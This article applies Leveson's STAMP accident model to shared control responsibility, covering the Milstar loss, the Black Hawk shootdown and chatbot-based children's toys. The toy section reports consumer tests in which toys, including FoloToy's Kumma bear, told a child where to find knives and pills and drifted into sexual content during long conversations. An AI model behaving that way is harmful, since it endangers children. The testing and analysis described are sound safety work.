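# Overlapping and missing control responsibility among AI developers, deployers and users

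## How accidents happen when control is shared or left to no one

An AI product usually involves several parties. One company trains the underlying model, another builds an application on it, an organisation runs the application for its customers or staff, and people type into it or act on its output. Any of them may be able to stop a given harm with a safeguard, such as filtering the model's output, limiting which files the software can reach, or having a person check the result. Control responsibility is the task of enforcing a particular safety condition. It is missing when nobody enforces the condition, and it overlaps when two or more parties could enforce it, whether or not they coordinate. Overlap can lead to nobody enforcing the condition when each party relies on the others to do it.

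Engineers met this problem long before AI, in steelworks, cockpits and rocket programmes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a general model of accidents that covers it, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She set it out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) develops the model further and presents STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in advance.

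### Safety as a control problem

Leveson argues that many modern accidents happen while every part does what its designers asked of it. Most older models treat an accident as a chain of failures, each setting off the next, to be prevented with more reliable parts or backups for the unreliable ones. In one of Leveson's examples, a computer at a chemical reactor in England controlled the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. One day a signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the cooling water was only starting to increase. The software sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, as specified, and a more reliable computer would have done the same. The reactor overheated and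 vented its contents into the air.

Nobody had given the software the safety constraint it needed. A safety constraint is a condition that a system's behaviour must satisfy to avoid a given harm; here, water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate enforcement of such constraints. An investigator therefore looks for the constraint the system violated, and then for why the arrangements for enforcing it did not work.

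A controller is anything that enforces a constraint, such as a person, an organisation or a program. Leveson lists four conditions that any controller must meet, which she borrows from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Her simplest example is a household thermostat, which meets all four. Suppose a couple leave a holiday house empty for the winter. The constraint is that the rooms must stay above freezing, or the pipes will burst.

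- The controller needs a goal. For the thermostat this is the temperature on the dial, say 8°C.
- It needs a means of affecting the process. The thermostat can switch the boiler on and off.
- It needs a model of the process. The thermostat's model holds the current temperature, the set temperature and a rule that running the boiler warms the rooms.
- It needs a way to observe the state of the process, which here is a temperature sensor.

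The sensor's readings are feedback, and the circuit from controller to process and back is a control loop. An empty oil tank breaks the loop because the thermostat can no longer heat the house. A sensor on a sunny windowsill breaks it by giving a wrong reading, which makes the thermostat's model of the house inaccurate. Leveson emphasizes this kind of mismatch most, between the real state of a process and the controller's picture of it, which she calls the process model. She notes that the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring mistakenly thinking that the car deck doors were shut.

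When there are several controllers, each one's process model has to include the others. Suppose the thermostat has an off switch, and each member of the couple drives away thinking the other has turned it on. Both wanted to keep the pipes intact, and either could have checked the thermostat and pressed the switch, but each was wrong about what the other had done.

Control loops also form a hierarchy. Leveson's general diagram runs from legislatures at the top, through regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts, then company management, then project and operations managers, to the people and programs that handle the physical process. Each level passes constraints down and needs feedback from below on whether they hold. She draws two of these hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer may directly control only development,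 so it has to tell airlines the assumptions in its safety analysis about how they would fly the aircraft, and the airlines have to report back on how the aircraft performs.

### Boundary areas and overlap areas

In the 2004 paper, Leveson sorts control failures into three groups: inadequate enforcement of constraints, inadequate execution of control actions, and inadequate or missing feedback. A constraint may go unenforced because nobody identified the hazard, or because the actions meant to control a known hazard are inadequate. Those actions may be inadequate because the control procedure is faulty, a process model is wrong, or several controllers and decision makers coordinate badly. In the book, communication and coordination among controllers changes from a subcategory to one of three main categories, alongside the operation of the controller itself and the behaviour of the equipment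 it controls.

Leveson takes the details of bad coordination from the French ergonomist Jacques Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely in boundary areas and overlap areas. A boundary area is where two separately controlled processes meet, and people can be unsure whose control applies there. An overlap area is where two controllers act on the same process or have to cooperate to achieve one function.

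Leplat describes an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that was supposed to show transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. This could happen without either department being careless. The signal stood at the furnace but served the transport workers, so each department had a plausible reason to think the repair was the other's job.

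The same thing happened in an organisation full of checks when a Milstar military communications satellite was lost in 1999. The satellite cost about $800 million and its launcher another $433 million. Before the flight, an engineer at Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the prime contractor, had to assemble more than 700 constants into a "load tape", the file of mission-specific values for the rocket's computer. The electronic file he was meant to copy from had disappeared, so he typed some of the values by hand and entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The error reduced the measured roll rate to zero, so the flight software issued the wrong commands, the upper stage tumbled, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit of 549 by 3,347 miles instead of one at 22,300 miles.

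Leveson's reconstruction, which draws on the official accident report, covers at least six groups that checked something close to the faulty number.

| Who checked | What they checked | Why the error got past them |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed's control engineer | A printout of the constants, by eye | The two lists he compared wrote numbers in different formats |
| Lockheed's quality assurance staff | The sign-off report | They verified only that it had the right signatures |
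| Honeywell, maker of the measurement software | Its own software | It did not have the load tape |
| Lockheed's simulation laboratory | Both companies' software running together | It used a file built from the correct design values |
| Analex, Denver office (independent checker) | Whether the software implemented the design | It tested with default values |
| Analex, Cleveland office | Whether the design was sound | It worked from the design report, which had the right number |

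Nobody tested the software with the constants that would be used in flight, and everyone thought someone else was doing it. Lockheed's laboratory could have loaded those constants, but its engineers no longer knew this because that knowledge had been lost in a series of corporate mergers. The Denver team believed its simulation could not test them adequately. Either group would have caught the error if it had run the test. The prime contractor and the government had both approved the plan for independent checking, which left out this test.

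There was a warning a week before launch, when engineers at Cape Canaveral saw roll readings much lower than they expected and left a voice message for the design group in Denver. The people who discussed it attributed the change to a newly delivered tape. Nobody at the launch site was responsible for checking the tape once it was in the rocket.

Leveson classifies Milstar under boundary areas. It would fit almost as well under overlap, since at least two groups could have run the missing test, and she allows for both possibilities in her account of the launch-site warning. The distinction is more useful for finding trouble spots than for classifying cases afterwards.

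A clearer example of overlap is the crash of an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 on its approach to Bangalore on 14 February 1990. It killed 92 of the 146 people aboard, according to Aviation Safety Network. The recommended setting for an approach was "speed mode", in which the autothrottle holds the aircraft's airspeed. To engage it, both pilots had to switch off their flight directors, which show each pilot how to steer. In Leveson's account, the pilot switched off his own and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same, but the co-pilot did not. When the crew then selected a lower altitude, the aircraft went into "open descent" mode, which contributed to the crash short of the runway.

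The "co-pilot" in this account was a check airman, sitting in the right-hand seat to examine the pilot flying. That pilot was on the first of ten route checks he needed to qualify as captain, according to *Airbus A320-231*, a history of the flight by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. This could have blurred the division of labour, with the candidate trusting his examiner to have the right settings and the examiner leaving the settings to the candidate, though this is a guess about what the two pilots were thinking. In terms of the four conditions, each pilot had the goal and his own switch, but one had a mistaken model of what the other had done.

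Overlapping control can also fail when everyone responsible acts. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the automatic collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. Leveson points out that either set of instructions would have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed it.

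A second controller can still be a good idea. Airlines have good reasons to put two pilots in a cockpit, and accident cases leave out all the flights on which one pilot caught the other's mistake. Leveson's evidence for STAMP in 2004 was an informal trial on a handful of accidents, which can show that the model describes them well but not how often shared control fails. It is easier to support her narrower claim that a backup protects against a fault only if somebody has worked out what it covers, and that duplication adds complications of its own. On one experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, every software problem found in flight testing came from the part that managed the duplication, which was more complex than the control software itself.

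### Co-activity, distance and change

Leveson cites Leplat for the finding that, in the steel industry, 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of co-activity, where more than one group was at work, although these were only a small percentage of all activity areas. In the paper she attributes the number to Leplat's own study, but in the book she writes that Leplat cites a study of the industry.

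Neither account gives the number of incidents, the plants, the years or the definition of co-activity, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the exact value of the "small percentage", which is also missing. If co-activity made up 10 percent of the activity, an incident was about 18 times as likely there as elsewhere, per unit of activity. At 25 percent, the ratio drops to about six. Counting areas is also a poor substitute for counting hours worked, since a busy crossing point may be one area among many and still see much of the traffic. It is also unclear whether the places where departments meet were more dangerous to begin with, because heavy loads and hot metal are transferred there, and whether the people who classified the incidents already knew the outcomes. The figure covers damage to equipment, so it has no direct bearing on injuries. It supports the view that shared areas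 deserved attention in the steelworks of the time, but it has little value as an estimate for any other industry, let alone for software.

Jean-Marie Faverge, a work psychologist whom Leveson also cites, proposed that boundaries between departments cause more trouble when more levels of management separate the workers in each department from their first common manager. Greater distance makes communication harder and increases uncertainty. In the Milstar programme, the common manager was far above the groups doing the testing, and Leveson finds the same distance in the 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by American fighters. These two cases do not test the idea, because they were picked for having gone wrong, but the idea suggests asking of any boundary how far up a dispute would have to go to reach someone who could settle it.

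A division of control that works at first can also stop working without anyone deciding to change it. Leplat calls this asynchronous evolution. One part of a system changes, and the parts that depend on it do not change to match. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept the same inertial reference software, and the first Ariane 5 was lost shortly after launch. Engineers designed the controls on early pacemakers for adults who would lie quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to implant the devices in children. The manufacturer of the Milstar satellite asked for the roll filter early in the programme, then found that it did not need one and told Lockheed so. Lockheed kept the filter on later flights for "consistency", and the mistyped constant that destroyed the mission was in that filter.

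### The four parties in an AI product

Four roles recur in AI products. The model developer trains and supplies the model. The application builder makes a product on top of it, such as a tutoring app or a coding tool. The operator is the organisation that runs an AI product for its own purposes, for example a hospital or an airline with a chatbot on its website. The end user interacts with the product or relies on its output.

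Laws and company documents divide the chain from developer to user at different points, and the same word can mean different parties. In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model or a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Anthropic's term "operator" includes businesses that build applications on its Claude models.

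| Role | Closest term in the EU AI Act | Term in Anthropic's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Anthropic itself |
| Application builder | Provider of an AI system | Operator |
| Operator | Deployer | Operator |
| End user | No equivalent for purely personal use; a professional user may be a deployer | User |

One firm may fill several of these roles. A company that trains a model and offers its own chatbot to the public is developer, builder and operator. A bank that builds an assistant for its staff on another company's model is builder and operator, and its employees are the end users. The number of firms sharing the roles affects the distance that Faverge had in mind. If the people who train the model and the people who run the product work for the same company, they have a common manager. If they work for separate companies, the first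 level above both in Leveson's hierarchy consists of regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts. Below that level, the companies are connected only by their contracts and whatever they choose to tell each other.

The four conditions of control are also often split among the parties in the chain. A model developer can change how the model behaves everywhere but may see little of how a particular hospital uses it. The hospital sees the use but usually cannot alter the model. An application builder between them can add filters or cut permissions, provided it knows what the developer's safeguards already catch. This arrangement carries a constant risk of asynchronous evolution, because the developer can replace the model behind an application while the builder's tests and filters still fit the old one.

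### Control responsibility, liability and blame

Control responsibility concerns who was enforcing a particular constraint and by what means. It can differ from liability, which is the legal question of who must pay or face a penalty after a harm, and from blame, which is a moral question. For example, a court can hold a company liable for something it had no practical way to prevent, and a company may owe nothing under its contract for a harm it could easily have prevented.

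Leveson keeps the questions apart because investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop too early. They work backwards through the events until they reach a person or a part that seems a suitable culprit. The Bangalore crash can be explained this way. The FAA's *Indian Airlines Flt 605 A320 VT-EPN Accident Report* (2022) reproduces the Indian court of inquiry's observation that the pilots failed to convert from idle/open descent mode to speed mode. An investigator using STAMP would also ask why an approach setting depended on two separate switches, and how each pilot was supposed to know the position of the other's switch.

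Leveson's fullest illustration is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew meant to steer for a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their approach chart. One of the pilots typed R into the flight computer, which used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the error, each sufficient by itself to account for the events. Two concern the pilots. The others are the mismatch between chart and computer, the design of the computer's display, the airline's training, the failure of the company that supplied both the charts and the navigation data to tell airlines that the two differed, and the lack of any international standard for such data. She concedes that such an analysis will probably be of little use in a lawsuit, because it does not assign blame to a specific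 person or group.

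## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. US Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone from Incirlik in Turkey, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters flew people and supplies in from Diyarbakir, also in Turkey. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, the pilots of two F-15 fighters mistook two Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Fifteen were American, and the others included British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish citizens.

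*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) describes the shootdown as a violation of the constraint that nobody may fire weapons at friendly aircraft. Commanders knew the hazard well and had several safeguards against it. The aircraft carried equipment to identify each other electronically. The rules of engagement were deliberately slow, to give senior officers time to check. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that works as an airborne control tower, was tracking traffic in the zone and had spoken to both the helicopters and the fighters that morning.

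### The flight to Irbil

The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters, checked in with the AWACS by radio and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq where the Army had a forward headquarters. Half an hour later they reported leaving for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, and an AWACS controller resumed tracking them. Then mountains hid them from the radar. The computer kept moving their marker across the screen at their last known speed and heading, but without the "H" that showed it was a helicopter. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to draw his attention to the spot. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

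The F-15s arrived at 10:20, with orders to search the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else came in. A minute later the controller deleted the helicopters' marker. The senior director testified that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. The crew did not want to send an inaccurate picture to commanders on the ground, who saw the same symbols.

The lead pilot soon picked up a low, slow contact on his radar. His equipment showed a friendly reply for about a second and then none, which nobody has fully explained. He reported the contact to the AWACS, and the controller answered "clean there", meaning that nothing showed at that position. Three minutes later the pilot reported it again. The controller answered "hits there", meaning that the AWACS now had radar returns too, rather than "paint there", the phrase for a friendly aircraft.

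Each fighter then made one pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot flew by at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to the side, checked a book of silhouettes and reported two Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew. His wingman radioed "Tally two". Each pilot fired one missile. The encounter had lasted about seven minutes.

### Who was watching the helicopters

Aboard the AWACS, the enroute controller handled friendly aircraft flying to and from the zone, and the zone controller handled those inside it. The senior director supervised both. The surveillance officer ran a separate section that identified unknown aircraft. The Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the air commander, could order fighters to break off an attack.

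The surveillance officer testified that her section was responsible for the area south of the 36th parallel, and that the other controllers tracked and identified everything north of it. The other controllers said that surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft wherever they were. Leveson concludes that the controller for the northern area thought the surveillance officer was covering his area too, and acted on that belief. Air Force regulations supported his view, since they made surveillance responsible for all unidentified aircraft in the zone. The parallel was the zone's southern edge, so by the surveillance officer's account, her section was not responsible for identifying any aircraft in the zone.

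Witnesses were testifying under threat of court-martial, and Leveson and colleagues say only that there was confusion about who was in control of what. The surveillance officer's actions do not quite fit the line she described. She placed an arrow for an aircraft north of that line, then adjusted the radar to pick up slower objects. She may have been helping with what she saw as someone else's job. The division of work between friendly and unknown aircraft also had a weakness. The Black Hawks began the morning as friendly aircraft under the enroute controller, but after he deleted their marker they reappeared on his screen as unknown.

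The enroute controller was supposed to hand over each friendly aircraft as it entered the zone. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Most Black Hawk flights ran between Diyarbakir and Zakhu and spent only a few minutes inside the zone, so two handoffs seemed a waste of effort and the enroute controller kept control of the helicopters. The usual route therefore lay in a boundary area where it was unclear who had control. The enroute controller testified that there were "no set procedures for any of the helicopters". Another controller recalled an instructor saying of them in a briefing, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

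As a result, the zone controller, who was talking to the fighters, had never spoken to the helicopters. The enroute controller had spoken to them, but the helicopter pilots gave their destination as "Lima", the code name for Irbil. He did not know which town that was and thought they were still near the edge of the zone. Leveson writes that the practice appeared safe until the day the helicopters went further in than usual, but elsewhere she says that they had frequently flown that far during the previous three years. If so, the arrangement had been unsafe on many earlier days without anything happening to reveal it.

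| Controller | Mistaken belief | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | They were the first friendly aircraft in the zone that day | Helicopter times on their flight schedule, or a warning from the AWACS |
| Black Hawk pilots | The AWACS was following them by the code names they reported | A query from the AWACS about their route |
| Enroute controller | The helicopters were near the edge of the zone | Looking up "Lima" |
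| Zone controller | Surveillance was identifying aircraft in his area | A handoff, or an agreed list of who tracked what |
| Surveillance officer | Her duty ended at the 36th parallel | The same list, or an answer to her arrow |
| Airborne Command Element | The fighters would ask him before firing | A direct call from the pilots, which the rules required |
| Task force commander | The AWACS tracked the helicopters, and every squadron had their flight times | A check on AWACS crews and F-15 briefings |

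The AWACS crew clearly met two of the four conditions of control. They wanted to prevent friendly fire, and any controller could have radioed the fighters that American helicopters were in the area. The mountains made their feedback patchy, but the AWACS still received friendly identification signals from the helicopters for several minutes before the attack. The crew members lacked an accurate process model of where the helicopters were and what the rest of the crew were doing about them.

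### Two chains of command

The Army's coordination centre assigned the helicopters their missions, while the Air Force component directed the movements of every aircraft in the zone. The two had no common commander below Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who led the whole task force.

The Army asked permission for the flight to Irbil on 12 April, and the commander approved it the next day. The Army learned of the approval, but nobody passed the details to the Air Force office that wrote the daily flight orders. Those orders listed the Black Hawks with departure times "as required", and the one-page schedule that the F-15 pilots carried on their knees left out the helicopters.

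Air Force commanders relied on the AWACS to fill the gap. According to the official investigators, the normal procedure was for helicopter crews to radio their plans to the AWACS, which relayed them to everyone else. The AWACS crew could not relay these plans because it ignored the helicopters and did not know the code names.

By the time of the shootdown, the people who might have noticed the lack of coordination had left. The mission changed in September 1991, and the task force reorganised without updating its operations plan. It abolished the post that had handled communication between the Army and the Air Force and did not replace it. From December 1993, nobody from the helicopter detachment attended the weekly scheduling meeting, and the last staff member who actively coordinated helicopter flights with the Air Force left in January 1994.

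General Pilkington received misleading feedback. He had flown dozens of times as a passenger on the Black Hawks, heard the pilots report their positions in code, and assumed the AWACS was tracking them. He also flew F-16s and attended that squadron's briefings, which included the helicopters' flight times. The squadron's staff had made a special effort to collect those times because the F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron across the street normally flew high and had not made that effort. Black Hawk pilots had provided better feedback in October 1993, when they complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often and asked for radios that could reach the fighters, but they got the radios only after the shootdown.

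The scheduling gap was easy to close once someone looked at it. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that commanders had added helicopter flight times to the daily orders within 24 hours of the shootdown.

### Official findings and individual error

After a 42-day investigation, an Air Force-led accident board described a chain of events in which the task force failed to give clear guidance, its components misunderstood their responsibilities, and the AWACS crew made mistakes. The board found that the lead pilot then misidentified the helicopters and that his wingman failed to say he could not identify them. The Secretary of Defense shortened this account to four points. A separate Air Force task force of more than 120 people named two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew had given the pilots an inaccurate picture, and the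 pilots had misidentified the target.

Leveson objects that lists like these hide most of what there is to learn. Her objection fits the shorter versions better than the board's, whose chain of events began with the commanders. More usefully, she keeps asking why errors happened. She explains, for example, why the Black Hawks were using the wrong radio frequency and identification code for the zone, which could otherwise look like carelessness by their pilots. She traces the code to the daily orders, which had existed in two versions for at least two years. The Army's version did not mention that the zone had its own code. The frequency was apparently a deliberate safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, but nobody had told the people who wrote the fighters' procedures. The explanation for the frequency comes from testimony that only Joan Piper, the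 mother of one of the victims, reported in her book on the case.

The code may not have affected the outcome. The board blamed it for the fighters' failure to get one type of electronic reply, but a later Air Force analysis found that the settings the pilots described should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters were using.

GAO criticised the board for leaving out evidence against the pilots. The rules required them to report an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, and they had not done so. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from another officer in that role to break off an attack, and the director of air operations had reminded the squadron that such orders were final. Officials also described an intense rivalry between the F-15 and F-16 pilots, and two F-16 pilots were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The helicopters were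 flying slowly away from the Kurdish security zone and threatened nobody. According to the mission director on the ground, the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the no-fly zone.

This is strong evidence that the pilots acted too fast, and a STAMP analysis can fully accept it, but more care by the pilots might not have prevented the shootdown. Test pilots who repeated the passes for the board could not identify the Black Hawks or see the American flags painted on them. The F-15 pilots' training had included few pictures of helicopters and none of Black Hawks with the external fuel tanks they carried that day, which made them look more like Hinds. GAO found it hard to say whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome. The officer in that role could have stopped the attack, but he thought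 the Black Hawks had landed elsewhere, and he testified that he had "no idea what those little blips mean" on the radar display in front of him.

The two pilots also relied on each other. The lead pilot took the wingman's "Tally two" as confirmation that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman said he meant only that he saw two helicopters, and told investigators, "I expected to see Hinds based on the call my flight leader had made." He later testified that he could identify them as Hinds, so his account is hard to rely on. If his first version is accurate, the helicopters were never independently identified, because each pilot was relying on the other's judgement to check his own.

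The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him; most of the others received letters of reprimand or milder letters. Two of the legal recommendations shifted responsibility to someone else. The officer who examined the AWACS crew's conduct advised against homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an independent intervening act. The officer who heard the case against the wingman recommended dropping it because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the target. Both conclusions may be right about guilt, but neither helps to decide who should identify aircraft in future operations.

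### Snook's account of practical drift

Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) gives a rival explanation, which he calls practical drift. People adjust written procedures in ways that make sense for their own work. Over time, different groups move away from the rules in different directions, while each still expects the others to follow them. This causes trouble when the groups suddenly have to depend on one another.

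Leveson accepts much of this. Her analysis also describes Army and Air Force practice adapting and diverging over three years without an accident, and the abandoned handoff is a clear case of it. She disagrees with Snook about why the AWACS crew coordinated so badly. He points to the crew's never having trained together and to a broken radar console that had forced the enroute controller to sit away from the zone controller. She replies that enroute controllers normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side, and that experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about who handled them. She thinks a more plausible cause is that management had never given the crews guidance or divided the work clearly.

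Commanders had foreseen some drift, so they stationed instructors permanently in Turkey to fly with each new AWACS crew on its first mission and explain actual practice. Two were aboard on 14 April, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep in the back. Their absence may have made little difference, since the one asleep later testified that he had not thought it necessary to brief crews on the code names. The instructors had also learned the local practice, so they were poorly placed to notice that it had become dangerous.

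## Children's toys built on general-purpose chatbots

Nobody has authority over all the parties behind a talking toy built on a chatbot, whereas in northern Iraq one general commanded both the Army helicopters and the Air Force fighters. The toy maker designs the body and writes instructions for the character. A model developer such as OpenAI supplies the language model that composes the replies, and a parent sets up the toy and leaves it with a child. Mattel could check everything its 2015 Hello Barbie doll might say, because the doll chose its replies from thousands of lines by human writers. A chatbot toy composes a new reply each time, so somebody has to keep it from producing sexual content or telling a child where to find dangerous objects.

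### PIRG's tests of four toys

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, bought four chatbot toys for its yearly report on toy safety. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe the tests. One toy, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection for long enough to take part. The other three were:

- Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to xAI's model of the same name
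- Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen, for ages 5 to 10
- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, which gave no age range

The researchers set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no such setting. They asked all three toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, drugs and violence. They raised the adult topics early in a conversation and again in exchanges of ten minutes to an hour.

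Grok refused to answer most of the questions about dangerous objects, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3 named likely places to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the customer chose another model, named places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When asked about knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block on the counter and added that a child should ask an adult for help.

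Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but it was then using Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, instead of OpenAI's model. The researchers had switched models, which any customer could do on FoloToy's website. Later press accounts often did not distinguish between the two models. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), for example, linked OpenAI's action against FoloToy to advice on finding and igniting matches, without mentioning Mistral.

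The sexual content came from GPT-4o. In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information and change the subject. In one longer conversation, the researchers moved from the cartoon *Peppa Pig* to ideas for a date and then mentioned "kink". Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations of up to an hour, it described sexual positions and teacher-student role-play, and brought up some of these subjects itself.

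Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a young child is unlikely to spend an hour asking a toy bear about kink. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, so the results are examples of what each toy could say, not a measure of how often it fails. The answers about knives and pills are more worrying for small children, because the researchers got them by asking a plain question.

OpenAI had already said in August 2025 that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." The other two toys suggest that a toy maker can compensate for this. Miko 3 kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it a duller companion but also harder to lead gradually towards a forbidden subject. Grok still steered away from weapons after a long and cheerful discussion of Norse warriors. Curio does not say which models it uses, but it names OpenAI and Perplexity among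 the companies that may receive children's data, so Grok may have used a model similar to Kumma's. If it did, Curio's own safeguards probably account for much of the difference between the two toys.

### Suspension and return to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies" within about a week of the report, according to OPB. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund told its supporters on 25 November that FoloToy had stopped selling all its AI toys. Combs (2025) reported that the company then changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit. The bear reportedly moved to Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and went back on sale.

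When PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The audit, a different model or general improvements in chatbots could each explain the change. Whatever the cause, FoloToy was able to sell a bear that passed this part of the test, but it did so only after PIRG had embarrassed the company.

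Meanwhile, it had become hard to tell which model FoloToy's products used. In March 2026 the company still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* considers three explanations: the claim was false, FoloToy had opened an account under another name, or it was running one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI did not clarify which was correct. Parents and shops have no practical way to check which model a toy uses, so they have to rely on what the toy maker tells them.

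Even a fully effective suspension would have solved only part of the problem. It would have removed OpenAI's model, but Kumma's customers could already choose between models from several companies. OpenAI could not have stopped the match-lighting instructions, because they never passed through its service.

### Rules for children and rules for developers

According to Landymore, OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18. Toy makers use the same models through developer accounts, which have separate terms. PIRG argued that toy companies had found a gap between these two sets of rules, according to the NBC News report *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

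The gap is clearest at OpenAI. When PIRG asked about toys in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. It also pointed to its usage policies, which require companies that build on those models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to "age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content". A five-year-old therefore may not use ChatGPT, but FoloToy could put the underlying model in a toy bear for the same child if it added adequate safeguards. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a toy maker can restrict a character to a few harmless subjects, which would ruin a general chatbot. But the rule makes the child's safety depend on the toy maker's safeguards, and OpenAI has to find out whether the toy maker has added them.

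Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that Google's developer terms for Gemini prohibit its use in products for under-18s. OpenAI's terms ban products that "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors but otherwise allow broad access. PIRG nevertheless found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Gemini. Gadget Review lists Miko's robots among the products using it, and Murray and colleagues had already found a case study published by Google that seemed to describe Gemini as part of the safeguards on Miko's products. Google may have separate terms for business customers like Miko, but if it does not, it was advertising a use that its own rules forbid.

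### "Not for Kids. Found in Toys."

PIRG examined the gap in a March 2026 study with this title. The study found more than 20 toys whose makers claimed to use leading companies' models. According to Gadget Review, PIRG also applied for developer access to five companies' models under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", in PIRG's words, and required little more than an email address, a credit card and acceptance of the terms. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated a children's teddy bear on each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time.

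The imitation bears never went on sale, so the study does not show that any of the companies would have overlooked a real product with thousands of users. But four of them did not collect a basic fact about the customer when it would have been easiest to do so. R.J. Cross, who led the research, told Landymore that if she ran an AI company she would at least want a list of everyone who said they were making a product for children. Anthropic's question would produce such a list if developers answered honestly. The question did not stop PIRG from building a bear on Anthropic's platform, so its value depends on what Anthropic does with the answers.

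### The four conditions of control

A toy must not give a child sexual content or help the child find or use dangerous objects. Four parties might enforce this constraint.

| Party | Goal | Means | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Written policies to protect minors | Train the model, filter its output, suspend the toy maker | May not know that a given account belongs to a toy | Can scan the text that passes through its service |
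| Toy maker | Must protect minors under its supplier's terms; risks its reputation | Choose the model, write its instructions, add filters, limit its memory | Knows that children are the users; may overrate the model's own safeguards | Can test the toy before sale and review conversations |
| Parent | Wants the child to be safe | Switch the toy off, adjust a few settings | May assume that a toy on sale is safe | Depends on the toy, from full transcripts to nothing |
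| Child | None that we can rely on | Stop talking | Cannot judge what is dangerous or unsuitable | Hears every reply |

As the toy maker, FoloToy comes closest to meeting all four conditions, so it is the first candidate for responsibility for Kumma's poor results. Unlike some competitors, it did not claim on its website to have built robust safeguards. Kumma deflected some questions in short exchanges, but this may have been mostly due to GPT-4o's own training. FoloToy may have relied on that training to hold while OpenAI, in its policies, relied on FoloToy to add safeguards, leaving each company wrongly believing that the other had dealt with the problem. FoloToy has not explained what it assumed, and it may simply have done little about the problem.

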